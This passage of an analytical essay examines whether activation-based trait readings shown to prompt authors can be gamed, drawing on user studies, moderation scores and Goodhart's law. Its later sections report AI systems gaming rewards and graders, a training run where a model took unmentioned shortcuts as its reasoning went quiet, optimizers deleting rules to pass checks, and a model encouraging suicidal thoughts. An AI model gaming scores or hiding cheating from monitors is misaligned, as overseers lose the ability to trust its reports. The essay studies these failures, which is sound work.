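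The best evidence so far comes from four conversations that the team describes in detail. Participant P224 had the live display and asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends and getting into audiobook narration. P224 glanced at the chart but set it aside, explaining that "I can read how the AI responded", and afterwards called the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. Yet the empathy score was negative on every turn, averaging −0.38. Karny and colleagues present this as a failure to use the display, although they grant that the replies read as supportive on the surface.

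P224 was probably right, at least in the ordinary sense of the word. The low end of the empathy scale came from prompts that told Llama to focus only on facts and dismiss the other person's feelings, and a good answer about audiobook narration consists largely of facts. The score may therefore drop when the subject is practical, however kind the reply. Two of the other conversations fit this explanation. The score fell from 0.08 to −0.65 when participant P146 moved on to retirement accounts, and it averaged −0.46 while participant P229 asked about politics and savings. Three conversations can't prove this, and P146's also supports the score. P146 had only the static chart, which showed a mildly empathetic chatbot, but found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring" from the text alone, which agrees with the low score P146 hadn't seen.

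The fourth case, which concerns sycophancy, is more troubling. Participant P234 talked to an assistant whose system prompt told it always to obey the user. P234 thought that the chatbot "matched prompt very well" and rated it mildly sycophantic. On 10 of 13 turns, its score was close to the honest end of the scale, at −0.74 or beyond. The team therefore counted P234 among the worst-calibrated participants and suggested that they had clung to their first impression. They may have, but it is reasonable to call a chatbot sycophantic when it has been told to obey, and von Klinski and colleagues found that lie detectors often give good scores for following instructions.

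### Reasons to trust the activations anyway

Karny and colleagues chose activations over a classifier that reads the replies. They argue that a model might favor a user's prejudice over the facts and word its answer so that nothing looks amiss. A careful reader would then miss the sycophancy, but the activations would show it. This is a good reason to use activations to measure sycophancy and a better one for deception, where the words may be chosen to mislead. It is a weaker reason for empathy, because the kindness of advice depends mostly on how it reads to the person who gets it.

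They also rely on earlier work that ties such directions to behaviour. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 characters and found a direction that separates the usual helpful assistant from the rest. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B moved away from the assistant along this direction and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. When the researchers held the activations within a normal range, harmful replies became less common. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because they changed the activations directly. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the comparison that the MIT study lacks. In a model trained to turn evil when a trigger appears, the score along an "evil" direction rose together with a separate measure of how evil the replies were.

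Both results make it more likely that a well-built direction tracks something real. Neither covers the six scores in the MIT display, which come from a different model and are taken from the last token before the reply, while both studies used activations from the reply itself. A model trained to switch between normal and evil is also a much easier case than a support chatbot that flatters slightly. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that directions built from trait descriptions or final tokens may capture only how a trait is expressed, not the underlying pattern of behaviour. An empathy score that falls whenever the conversation turns to pensions would be an example.

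When the reader and the score disagree about sycophancy, the author can test her chatbot by asking it the same question twice, once as a user who wants to cut off his family and once as a user who wants to make peace with them. If the chatbot tells both users they are right, it is sycophantic, regardless of the score or how thoughtful each reply sounds on its own.

### Watching what moves the score

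Participant P229 used the live display as Karny and colleagues had intended. Over nine questions, P229 would "watch it swing as I asked a new question", compare the percentages, and note which questions moved them most. Before the chat, P229 expected the chatbot to be empathetic (0.4) and afterwards rated it at −0.4, very near the chatbot's average score of −0.46. P229 finished among the best-calibrated tenth of the live group.

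By the study's measure this is a success, though P229 may have learned more about the display than about the chatbot. It also looks a lot like the first half of gaming, because P229 varied the input, watched the number and kept track of what worked, with no motive beyond curiosity and an instruction to work out how the chatbot's behaviour changes. The interface encourages this by highlighting the message behind the biggest change in the reading, which the designers did so that users would learn how their own words affect the model. People with the live display also reported consulting it considerably more often than people with the static one (d = 0.68). A prompt author who wanted a lower sycophancy reading would learn just as much from the same features.

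A developer with a launch threshold to meet would have a live display of the score, a prompt they could edit and a reason to improve the score. Neither study tested that combination. Participants in the 2025 study could rewrite their prompts but had nothing to gain from a better score, and those in the 2026 study could watch the score change but could not edit the system prompt.

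## Where are safety scores already shown to the people they judge, and what followed?

Outside the laboratory, many people already see a score for something they have written, can edit the text, and benefit when the score improves. Developers who build on commercial models get safety ratings back from the provider. News sites have warned commenters that a comment looked toxic before publishing it, and Google used to grade websites publicly. Hardly any of these scores come from activations, but unlike the MIT volunteers, the people who saw them had a reason to improve them.

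### What the large providers return

Google offers Gemini to developers through two services. One is for businesses and was long known as Vertex AI. Google has since made it part of its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, according to Google Cloud's *SafetySetting*. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* covers this service, and Google's *Safety settings* covers the simpler Gemini API as of October 2026. The table compares both with Microsoft's service as of May 2026, OpenAI's as of November 2026, and two research displays that do read activations.

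| Service | What the developer or visitor sees | Form | Signal comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini through Vertex AI | Probability and severity of harm in the reply, for four categories | Numbers from 0 to 1, bands, and a "blocked" mark | Content of the reply |
| Gemini API (2026 version) | An error code when a filter blocks the prompt or reply | Verdict | Content of the prompt or reply |
| Azure OpenAI, now in Microsoft Foundry | Severity of hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm; whether the prompt is an attack | Four bands for severity, true or false for attacks | Text and images |
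| OpenAI moderation | Confidence that the content falls into each of 13 categories | Numbers from 0 to 1, with a verdict for each category and overall | Text and images |
| Neuronpedia's Assistant Axis demonstration | Where the model stands between "role-play" and "assistant" | Position on a line | Activations |
| Goodfire's Ember (December 2024 to February 2026) | Concepts active inside the model at a chosen word | Named concepts, each with an adjustable strength | Activations |

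The commercial services check what goes into a model and what comes out. Microsoft runs classifiers on text and images, and OpenAI's moderation model is separate from the chatbot. Google's documentation describes filters that assess content but does not mention the activation probes Google has added to Gemini. None of the three services has a category for sycophancy or deception, so a support chatbot that praises a man for cutting off his family would probably pass them all.

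Google reports precise safety scores, but they can vary widely for the same prompt. Google Cloud's sample code includes a prompt for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe, with the instruction "Be as mean as possible." In one sample result, the reply scores 0.72 for harassment and the filter blocks it. In another, the reply to the same prompt scores 0.0003. The samples name different versions of Gemini, which may explain some of the gap. But the filter scores the reply, and a model can answer the same prompt in many ways. If a developer edits a prompt, tries it once and sees a lower score, the drop may be due to chance rather than the edit.

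Google also returns less than it used to. In late 2025 it still attached safety ratings to each reply from the Gemini API. These were bands rather than numbers, because the numerical score worked only through Vertex AI, according to React Native Firebase, a toolkit for app developers. In the newer version of the API, a blocked request returns an error code and the advice "Please modify your input and retry". Developers can still see the category and its probability by hovering over the message in AI Studio, Google's site for testing prompts. The filters are off by default for recent models, and on Vertex AI a filter that is off returns no scores. Google does not describe any of this as a defence against gaming, and advising developers to modify their input and retry would be strange if it were.

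Microsoft's service shows developers the same severity bands it uses to decide what to block. By default, the filter blocks content of medium severity or above and returns an error naming the category responsible, so a developer whose text is rated "low" knows it is one band away from a block. Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* explains that the bands are also available for filters that have stopped blocking, so she can watch them without setting anything off. For attempts to talk the model out of its rules, Microsoft returns only true or false. Whatever Microsoft's reason, the distinction is sensible, because a novelist trimming a violent scene has an honest use for a severity level and an attacker mostly doesn't.

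OpenAI shares its scores the most freely of the three. A developer can submit text on its own, without a reply, and get 13 scores back for free. OpenAI asks developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies, and warns that the scores may shift when it upgrades the model. Accuracy varies a good deal between categories. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports 0.95 for sexual content and 0.64 for threatening harassment, on a measure of how well the model catches harmful examples without false alarms, where 1 is perfect. A developer who works hard to lower the threatening harassment score is therefore relying on a rather poor measure.

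### Two displays that read activations

Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, has a January 2026 demonstration with Anthropic that runs two copies of Llama 3.3 70B side by side. One copy is unmodified, and in the other, software stops the activations from moving too far from the assistant's normal range, which Anthropic says cut harmful replies by about half. Visitors can replay conversations about isolation, sycophancy or tax fraud, or start their own. The underlying method, from Lu and colleagues, averages activations over every token in a turn, so it depends less on the final token than the MIT display does.

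Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) announced the demonstration in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, where they encouraged visitors to push the restricted model towards harmful or flattering replies and said they were curious how easily it could be done. Little was at stake, since Llama's weights are public and the demonstration does not guard anything.

Anthropic's results show how far such a reading can be trusted when nobody is trying to manipulate it. The researchers opened conversations with role-play instructions, measured how close the model was to the assistant end of the scale, and then made harmful requests. The model very rarely complied when it was near the assistant end, but when it was far away, some characters complied often and others did not. The openings were meant to move the model, so these results don't show whether a reading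 near the assistant end would still be a good sign if someone seeking harmful help were deliberately keeping it there.

These displays are also getting easier to build. Demir made one in a five-week course project in early 2026. It included a chart of how "assistant-like" each turn of a conversation was.

Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, launched Ember in December 2024 to let outsiders inspect and alter concepts inside two Llama models. In a demonstration in *Why you should care about AI interpretability*, Bissell (2025) told Llama to keep his email address confidential. It agreed, then gave out the address as soon as he asked. He clicked on the word "confidential" in its reply, found a concept related to sensitive information, and increased its strength by about 60 per cent. Llama then refused to give the address. This was only one refusal, but a prompt author who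 could see only the text would have had to guess at a new wording.

Before the launch, Goodfire removed concepts associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour from the public version, and let safety researchers ask for access to them. This protects against someone who would turn those concepts up, but it also means that an author checking a prompt for those problems would have found nothing. Goodfire withdrew the demonstration interface and the developer access in February 2026. The notice attached to Bissell's talk gives no reason, so the withdrawal isn't evidence of misuse.

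### Warning people about their own comments

The best evidence on how people respond comes from online comments. Perspective, a text classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, estimates how likely a comment is to seem toxic. An early public page described by The Daily Dot scored any text from 0 to 100 as soon as the writer stopped typing. Perspective API offers code for building similar tools. Researchers at the University of Washington soon published ways to get a lower score. The Coral Project, which made software for comment sections, later wrote that these methods "no longer seem to work" and that some phrases that had scored too low now scored higher.

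Publishers mostly showed commenters a warning instead of a number. According to OpenWeb's *Can machines change human behavior?* (2020), one trial covered 400,000 comments by 50,000 people on sites including AOL, Salon and Newsweek from May to July 2020. OpenWeb, which supplied the comment sections, ran the trial with Jigsaw. When the moderation software flagged a comment as risky, the writer saw a message suggesting another look and could edit the comment or post it anyway, according to Simon's *OpenWeb tests the impact of “nudges” in online discussions*. A control group saw no message. Editing could get a comment published that the software would otherwise reject or hold for a moderator.

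Lang's *Quality on the Open Web is on the Rise Thanks to “Nudges”* reports a larger follow-up from January 2021, with 1.9 million warnings on 41 publishers' sites. Jigsaw gives results for two news sites owned by McClatchy, and *Reconsidering Tweets* (2021) describes an experiment on Twitter.

| Trial | Edited | Posted anyway | Reposted to test the system | Gave up | Share of edits that counted as better |
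|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWeb, 2020 | 34% | 36% | 18% | 12% | 54% |
| OpenWeb, January 2021 | 33% | 30% | 16% | 21% | 58% |
| McClatchy, six weeks | 36% | about 40% | not given | about 20% | all, by definition |
| McClatchy, twelve weeks | 40% | about 40% | not given | about 20% | all, by definition |
| Twitter | 22% | 69% | not given | 9% | 37% |

About a third of commenters edited, which Jigsaw reasonably calls encouraging. Far fewer produced something better. In OpenWeb's first trial, 54 per cent of 34 per cent is about 18 per cent of those warned, and on Twitter the same sum gives about 8 per cent. (The McClatchy figures include only edits that reduced toxicity, so they are not comparable.)

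OpenWeb counted a comment as "better" if the software no longer rejected it outright, and Simon includes comments that went to a human moderator. Jigsaw makes the stronger claim that the same 54 per cent met community standards and were published. More importantly, a writer who disguised an insult well enough to get past the software would have counted as a success.

Jigsaw itself acknowledged that cynics might think the warnings merely teach people to avoid the classifier. It answered that OpenWeb's staff had compared a sample of comments before and after editing, and found that 44.7 per cent of the people who edited their comments had removed or replaced the offensive words and 7.6 per cent had rewritten the comment entirely. The other 47.7 per cent included people who complained about the warning, people who edited the wrong part, and people who, in Simon's phrase, "Tricked the automated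 system", for instance by disguising the spelling of an insult. Deliberate evasion therefore made up less than half of the edits, which does little to settle how far the warnings teach people to avoid the classifier.

The edits that counted as improvements were often slight. In Simon's example of a replaced word, "crap" became "stuff". In his example of a removed word, the writer deleted an abbreviated obscenity but still called Barack Obama a liar. In his example of a complete rewrite, a string of obscene abuse became "Waters you're headed to hell!!" The edited comments are milder and somewhat better for readers, but they are also what one would expect from people who had worked out which words the software flagged.

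OpenWeb also reports benefits for the whole site. Moderation approved 2 to 4 per cent more of the comments from people who could receive warnings than from the control group. But Perspective's scores feed into that moderation as well as triggering the warnings, so the trial partly measured success with the tool it was testing, as the MIT team did when it graded volunteers against its own display. The most dramatic figure comes from the Southeast Missourian, a local American newspaper, where Jigsaw says comments "very likely" to be toxic fell by 96 per cent. However, the paper redesigned its whole comment system at the same time, and the fall across all potentially toxic comments was 45 per cent.

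Twitter's experiment is more persuasive, partly because its result is modest. *Reconsidering Tweets* reports that people who received warnings posted 6 per cent fewer offensive tweets overall, including later ones, than people who did not. People who had only learned to get round the warnings would have had less reason to write differently afterwards.

Most people in these trials made little effort to get around the system, and OpenWeb made it difficult to do so. Each writer could revise each comment only once, which Simon says was meant to deter gaming, and publishers could suspend people who kept trying to post a rejected comment. Even so, 18 per cent of those warned tested the system by posting the comment again. By January 2021 a larger share of edits was getting through, which Lang attributes to users learning over time. They may have learned to be civil or what the software accepted,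 and Lang acknowledges that OpenWeb needed to study their intentions to interpret the results.

Perspective API is due to close on 31 December 2026, so it will not provide further evidence. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a measurement tool for research on language and online behaviour, and OpenAI used it as the baseline for its own moderation model. The same score was used both to coach writers and to measure how toxic their writing was.

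### Websites, vandals and students

Google's PageRank is the best-known case of a public score going wrong. It estimates a web page's importance from the links pointing to it, and from 2000 Google's browser toolbar displayed it as a whole number from 0 to 10. Site owners believed a higher number meant a higher place in search results and so more customers. Some presumably earned links by writing better pages, but many others bought links, swapped them or left them in strangers' comment sections. Link sellers set their prices by the toolbar number, even though it was coarse and Google updated it only every few months.

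Google stopped updating the public PageRank score in 2013 and removed it in 2016. It said it did so because the score had become less useful on its own and confused people about its importance. Many in the search business thought the trade in links was the bigger reason. Google kept using PageRank privately to rank pages. People still wanted a public score after it was removed. Companies that sell search advice now publish their own estimates of a site's authority, and people buy links based on them.

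Wikipedia's edit filters check each change as somebody tries to save it, and can record it, warn the editor or refuse it. The editor may see a warning or a refusal but no score, and an edit that satisfies the filter gets published. Anyone can read many of the filters. English Wikipedia's guidance is to hide a filter only when necessary, for example when a persistent vandal could read the rule and write around it. A warning can teach a newcomer who has deleted half an article by accident. A vandal can still try different edits until one goes through, but when the rule is hidden he has to work it out from the refusals.

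Students often see a similarity score, the percentage of an essay that matches other texts, before they hand the essay in, and a lower score spares them awkward questions about plagiarism. Mary Davis and Jude Carroll, who went through such reports with international students at Oxford Brookes University, reported in 2009 that the students copied less and cited sources better in later drafts. A tutor had explained each match to them, so the improvement can't be credited to the score alone. Without a tutor, a student can lower the score by learning to cite or by rewording copied sentences until they stop matching. Turnitin, the main supplier, lets teachers allow resubmission but makes students wait a day for a new report after the third attempt, which hinders repeated small adjustments.

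When Turnitin added a detector for AI-written text in 2023, it showed the scores to teachers but not to students. Students turned to other detectors, and to programs advertised as making AI text look human. Some wanted to hide their use of AI, while others had written every word themselves and feared a false accusation, since the detectors sometimes flag honest work. If a score is wrong often enough, honest people also have a reason to game it. The author of a short, harmless system prompt that gets an extreme reading on the MIT display would have a similar reason to game that reading.

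### What carries over to activations

Prompt writers will probably make small edits, as commenters did. Most commenters who changed anything changed a word or two, and the support chatbot's author began by deleting "whatever happens". She would likely stop when the bar looked healthy, just as commenters stopped when the software let them through. As with PageRank, once a score is worth money, people find the easiest way to raise or lower it. This applies more to the developer with a launch threshold than to the hobbyist. Trying a new version of a prompt also costs almost nothing, which makes it cheaper than buying links.

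The reassuring results of the comment trials apply less well to system prompts. The classifier scores the same text that upsets people, so a writer who removes an obscenity just to lower the score has still removed something upsetting. A system prompt does harm only when the chatbot acts on it, so an edit that lowers the score may not reduce the harm. The 54 per cent of edits that OpenWeb counted as better is therefore a poor forecast of how many prompt edits would improve a chatbot, and is likely too high.

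A live display also gives feedback faster than these systems. OpenWeb allowed one retry and Turnitin imposes a wait, but a live display recalculates after every edit, and an automated optimizer can request thousands of readings. Both limits would be easy to copy, but they would remove much of what makes a live display pleasant to use.

Activations may be harder to fool than text classifiers in one respect. A disguised spelling gets past a text classifier because the software fails to recognise a word that human readers still understand. But a prompt only works if the model itself understands it, so a good enough trait direction might detect the meaning however the author spells it. That would stop the crudest tricks, but not a rewording that the model understands and the direction misses.

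Checking for such a miss takes more work with a chatbot than it did at OpenWeb, where staff could compare two versions of a comment and see in seconds whether the writer had become more civil or just more careful. Somebody would have to collect several replies under each version of the prompt and compare those.

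## Why can a reading improve while the behaviour does not?

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. A sycophancy reading depends on such a regularity. In the MIT group's tests, lower readings went with prompts written to be more honest. The support chatbot's author relies on that pattern whenever she edits her prompt to bring the bar down.

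*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a measure can fail when people select for it: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The regressional form is the hardest to avoid because it can happen without bad intent or misunderstanding, whenever a prompt writer chooses between drafts by their readings.

### The luckiest of twenty drafts

Suppose the author writes 20 drafts, all sincere attempts at an honest chatbot, before she looks at any readings. She then scores them all and keeps the one with the lowest reading. That draft is probably less sycophantic than most of the others. Its reading is probably also too low, because every reading contains some error, and the lowest is likely to be one that the error reduced.

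Manheim and Garrabrant's model of this takes one line:

reading = behaviour + error

Behaviour here means how sycophantic the chatbot really is, in the same units as the display. Assume that the error is independent of the behaviour and that both follow a bell curve. The reliability, r, is the share of the readings' variance (the square of their standard deviation) that comes from behaviour:

r = Var(behaviour) / Var(reading)

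The best prediction of behaviour from a reading is a straight line whose slope is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the reading. Independent error adds nothing to the covariance, so the covariance equals the variance of the behaviour. The slope is therefore the variance of the behaviour divided by the variance of the reading, which is r. If a draft's reading is one standard deviation below the mean, its behaviour is, on average, better than the mean by r times that amount.

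The lowest of 20 independent values from a bell curve is, on average, about 1.87 standard deviations below the mean. Keeping the draft with the lowest reading should therefore produce an average real improvement of r × 1.87. The table shows results for more drafts, all in standard deviations of the reading.

| Drafts scored | Expected fall in the reading | Real improvement if r = 0.90 | Real improvement if r = 0.34 |
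|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.68 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.26 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 1.10 |

If her drafts' readings average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the winning draft will show a reading of about 0.31. If r is 0.90, the chatbot's behaviour warrants a reading of about 0.33, which is close enough. If r is 0.34, it warrants about 0.44, so two-thirds of the apparent improvement is due to luck.

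These values of r are only illustrative, because they are the highest and lowest R² from the 2025 validation by Karny and colleagues, which did not compare the scores with chatbots' behaviour. Reliability also depends on how much the drafts differ. Suppose that across a wide range of prompts the standard deviation is 3 for the behaviour and 1 for the error, so that r is 9/10. One author's drafts for one chatbot will be far more alike. If the standard deviation of their behaviour is only 1 and the error is unchanged, r drops to 1/2. A display can therefore be quite good at distinguishing a flattering chatbot from a critical one and still be poor at ranking five versions of the same support chatbot.

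Scoring the winning draft again won't reveal how much of its score was luck, because the same text run through the same model gives essentially the same activations, and therefore the same error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that regressional Goodhart looks like the easiest form to beat, because anyone who knows the reliability, r, can correct for it statistically. Here, the correction would be to multiply the apparent gain by r. That would make the prompt writer's expectations more realistic, but it wouldn't change which draft ranks first, and nobody knows r for her particular drafts.

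*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for software that detects made-up citations, used GEPA to improve a citation-checking prompt. GEPA is a program that rewrites a prompt using written feedback on its failures. On the 200 examples used for tuning, the prompt's score rose from 0.700 to 0.800. On 831 examples not used for tuning, it rose from 0.702 to 0.761, a little under 60 per cent as much. Some of the difference may have come from GEPA fitting the prompt to details of the tuning examples, rather than from luck alone.

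### When the author can see each reading

The calculation assumes that the author writes her drafts without seeing the reading. With a live display, she can check the reading after each edit and so accumulate its errors, on purpose or by accident. Suppose one edit lowers the reading by 0.10 and makes the chatbot less sycophantic by the same amount, while another lowers the reading by 0.15 and changes nothing else. She sees only the two numbers, so she keeps the second edit. After ten choices like that, the reading has fallen a long way but the chatbot is as sycophantic as before. The reliability measured on other people's prompts is no longer much of a guide to hers, because nobody had adjusted those prompts to suit the score.

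An author can make an edit that moves only the error without intending a trick. In the MIT group's tests, a prompt's length and punctuation affected its score even when the meaning stayed the same, so the bar may move just because she tidied up her prompt. Such edits are also often easier than real improvements. The support chatbot's author can reword her prompt in a few seconds, but to make the chatbot less sycophantic, she has to decide what it should say to a man who wants to cut off his family.

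Manheim and Garrabrant classify this as a type of causal failure called "metric manipulation". Their example is a teacher who raises grades by altering them, which teaches the students nothing. A causal failure can also happen by mistake, when someone takes a correlation for a cause. Perhaps people who write "honest" in a system prompt usually also say when the chatbot should disagree with its user, and only the second instruction makes it honest. The word "honest" will then predict an honest chatbot across thousands of prompts. An author who notices the pattern and adds only the word will lower the reading without making the chatbot more honest.

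Trait directions can have this problem because developers build them by subtracting the average activations for one set of replies from the average for another. The result includes everything that differed between the sycophantic and the honest replies, even vocabulary and tone that only happened to accompany the trait. A direction that changes behaviour when researchers alter the activations along it, as Anthropic's assistant direction does, could also respond to irrelevant features.

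In an extremal failure, the author pushes the score until her prompt no longer resembles those on which anyone checked it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its readings predict damage on ordinary days but not in a storm. The prompts in the MIT group's 2025 validation were three tidy sentences each. After an hour of trying to improve the score, the support chatbot's prompt might run to two pages and contain eleven reminders about honesty alongside the original instruction to always take the user's side. The validation doesn't show whether the score will reflect how the chatbot resolves that contradiction. *Embedded Agency* notes that extremal failure is harder to anticipate than regressional failure because the relationship can change sharply instead of gradually weakening.

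The adversarial form involves two parties with different aims. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions, one of which is the cobra effect, named after a story, probably a legend, that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. A launch threshold for sycophancy readings creates the same kind of incentive for a developer who previously had no interest in the readings.

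In the other version, the prompt writer wants harmful help from the start. He begins with prompts that would get it and keeps the one with the lowest reading. The monitor may look excellent in the provider's tests because nearly all ordinary prompts with low readings are harmless, but every prompt of his with a low reading is harmful. A false negative rate measured on ordinary traffic is therefore a poor guide to how often the monitor will miss him.

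The boundaries between the forms are not sharp, and Manheim and Garrabrant say the forms often occur together. The essay *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category, and that the regressional effect doesn't seem to be what Goodhart had in mind. Both complaints are reasonable. Goodhart was writing about governments acting on an economy, not about picking the best of a set of finished items. But the regressional effect matters as much as the other forms to someone deciding how far to trust a displayed reading, because it misleads people who have done nothing wrong when they pick the draft with the best reading.

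### Why more effort can make the result worse

In the bell-curve model, extra drafts always improve both the reading and the behaviour at least a little, although the gap between them widens. Researchers who train chatbots have found a worse pattern.

Developers often train a chatbot using a reward model, a second model that learns from people's preferences and scores the chatbot's replies. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when the reward model is imperfect. They used a stronger "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judgement and optimized replies to score well on a weaker one. The weaker model's score kept rising, while the gold-standard score rose at first, levelled off and then fell. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this happens both when developers train the chatbot and when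 they leave it unchanged and pick the highest-scoring of many replies.

An invented example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) helps show why true quality can fall while the score keeps rising. A model gives one of three replies. A good one, with a true quality of 0.9, appears 49 per cent of the time and scores 0.62. A mediocre one, with a true quality of 0.6, appears equally often and scores 0.48. A bad one, with a true quality of 0.4, appears only 2 per cent of the time, but the scorer mistakenly rates it highest, at 0.64. If someone draws several replies and keeps the highest-scoring one, average true quality first rises with the number of draws, then falls as the bad reply becomes more likely to be among them.

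| Replies drawn | Average score of the one kept | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

With five draws, the scorer usually picks the good reply. With 20, there is a one-in-three chance that the bad reply has appeared at least once, and the scorer picks it whenever it appears. With 100, the scorer nearly always picks the bad reply. The chosen reply's score keeps rising as the number of draws increases. An ordinary validation would not have revealed the problem, because the correlation between score and quality is 0.88 across the model's normal output.

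The same could happen with prompts. If one rewording in fifty lowers the sycophancy reading while making the chatbot worse, an author who tries three versions probably won't find one, but a program that tries a thousand almost certainly will.

The curve doesn't always have this shape. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calculates a similar example with five possible outputs. When the scorer overrates the rare, bad outputs, stronger selection first raises true quality from 0.31 to about 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10. When the scorer overrates an output that is already common, quality falls from the first step. A scorer that is wrong by the same amount on every output does no harm, because it still ranks them correctly. So the size of the average error matters less than which outputs the scorer gets wrong and whether the search can reach them.

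El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove a more general version in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They call the law "weak" when pushing the measure too far is useless for the real goal, and "strong" when it does damage. They show that the outcome depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is extreme. The figures for 20 drafts look fairly benign because the bell curve makes very large errors extremely rare. Nobody has published the distribution of errors for a trait display. Finding it would require comparing the display's readings with behaviour, which the MIT group has not yet done.

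Gao and colleagues warned against extrapolating from their results because they thought their models were too weak to manipulate a score actively, while later models might be able to. Newer systems show much the same gap. *SpecBench* (2026) reports that the more steps coding agents spent revising their programs, the more their scores on visible tests exceeded their scores on hidden ones. Asking the agents to critique their own work helped only in some settings. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), training raised the reward that agents could observe, while their performance on hidden safety goals stayed the same or got worse. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes legal models that became wordier and used more citations and jargon while avoiding any commitment to an answer. The diagnostic score that the researchers had meant to catch this behaviour also failed to detect it.

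### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Google has published a case in which the signal was a model's written reasoning, which developers read to find out whether the model is cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of getting a good grade without properly doing the task. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

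According to the accompanying safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to cheating appeared 61 per cent less often in the model's reasoning. Features of its solutions that go with cheating became 26 per cent more common. Anyone who tracked cheating by the vocabulary of the reasoning would therefore have thought it was falling when it was rising.

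In a similar run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate, so the penalty likely caused the decline in mentions. Google's analysis looked back at one small run that played no part in any released model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models. At the end of training, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts it took, and a careful reader of its reasoning would have caught many of them.

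*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a similar result, although nobody was penalising talk of cheating. The researchers added a common training penalty that discourages a model from drifting too far from its original outputs. The model still learned to cheat, while its written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. One possible explanation is that the original model would have written honest-sounding reasoning, so writing it incurred the smallest penalty.

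Neither team meant to teach a model to hide anything. This is the point most relevant to a display, because the support chatbot's author doesn't mean to hide anything either when she revises her prompt and keeps the changes that improve the reading.

### Programs that rewrite prompts for a score

Automated prompt optimizers are closer to a display, since they change only the prompt, not the model. Wahi (2026) reports in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* on several months of running them on contract review, compliance checks and code assessment. One language model rewrote the prompt, another graded the results, and the system kept whichever prompt scored better.

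In one case the grader checked whether the system's explanations matched those of human reviewers. The optimizer changed the prompt so that every explanation opened with standard phrases full of terms that made the grader more likely to pass it. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the system became no better at finding defects. Nobody had told the optimizer which terms would help, and it found them by trying variations of the prompt and keeping the ones that worked.

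Another optimizer was supposed to bring a model's ratings of code, on a scale from 1 to 5, closer to experts' ratings. It replaced all the rating instructions with a placeholder. The model then returned text without any ratings, and the software that processed the results silently filled in a 3 every time. The model had previously given generous 4s and 5s, while the experts' ratings tended to be nearer to 3, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The system promoted the empty prompt as its best so far, and a person noticed the problem only later, during an audit.

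In a third case, a data error had marked a contract as acceptable although it lacked required tax clauses. The system kept correctly reporting the missing clauses, and the grader kept marking its answers wrong. The optimizer ended the disagreement by deleting the tax rules from the prompt.

These are one engineer's field notes, mostly from test sets of fewer than 50 cases, and Wahi picked them because something had gone wrong. They show that such failures happen in practice, but not how often. *PrefPO* (2026) calls the behaviour "prompt hacking" and found optimizers that altered the numerical limits stated in a task or restricted a model's vocabulary more than the task required.

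The best-controlled study found less damage than its researchers had expected. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) fixed their predictions in advance and then ran three optimizers, GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad, on three standard tasks. The starting prompt for the question-answering tasks contained several requirements, such as citing only paragraphs that appear in the source material and admitting when the material doesn't contain the answer. Han and Kim scored the optimizers only on correct answers and expected them to badly damage the other requirements.

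On one of the tasks, the rewritten prompts raised correct answers by 21 to 34 percentage points but seemed to damage citations, with valid ones falling by 11 to 42 points. But Han and Kim found that over 98 per cent of the new citation errors were replies that had been cut off. The rewritten prompts led the model to reason at length before answering, and a 200-token limit stopped it before it reached the citations. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the damage to citations vanished and accuracy rose again. The only lasting harm was to the format, because the prompt asked for a structured answer "and nothing else" and the model now often put its reasoning first.

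This is reassuring about neglected requirements, which seem to survive quite well when nothing works against them, but less reassuring about a sycophancy reading. Han and Kim's optimizers were scored on correct answers, and a program can hardly raise that score without getting more answers right. Wahi's were scored by a grader that favoured certain words. A trait direction is probably closer to that grader's score as a target, though none of these studies tested an optimizer on a display of activations.

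Han and Kim's results also suggest that reading the final prompt is a weak safeguard. The key phrase of each requirement was still there in 61 of 63 cases, but in 27 of those the model broke the requirement more often than before. A manager reading the optimized prompt would have seen the instruction about citations still in its original place.

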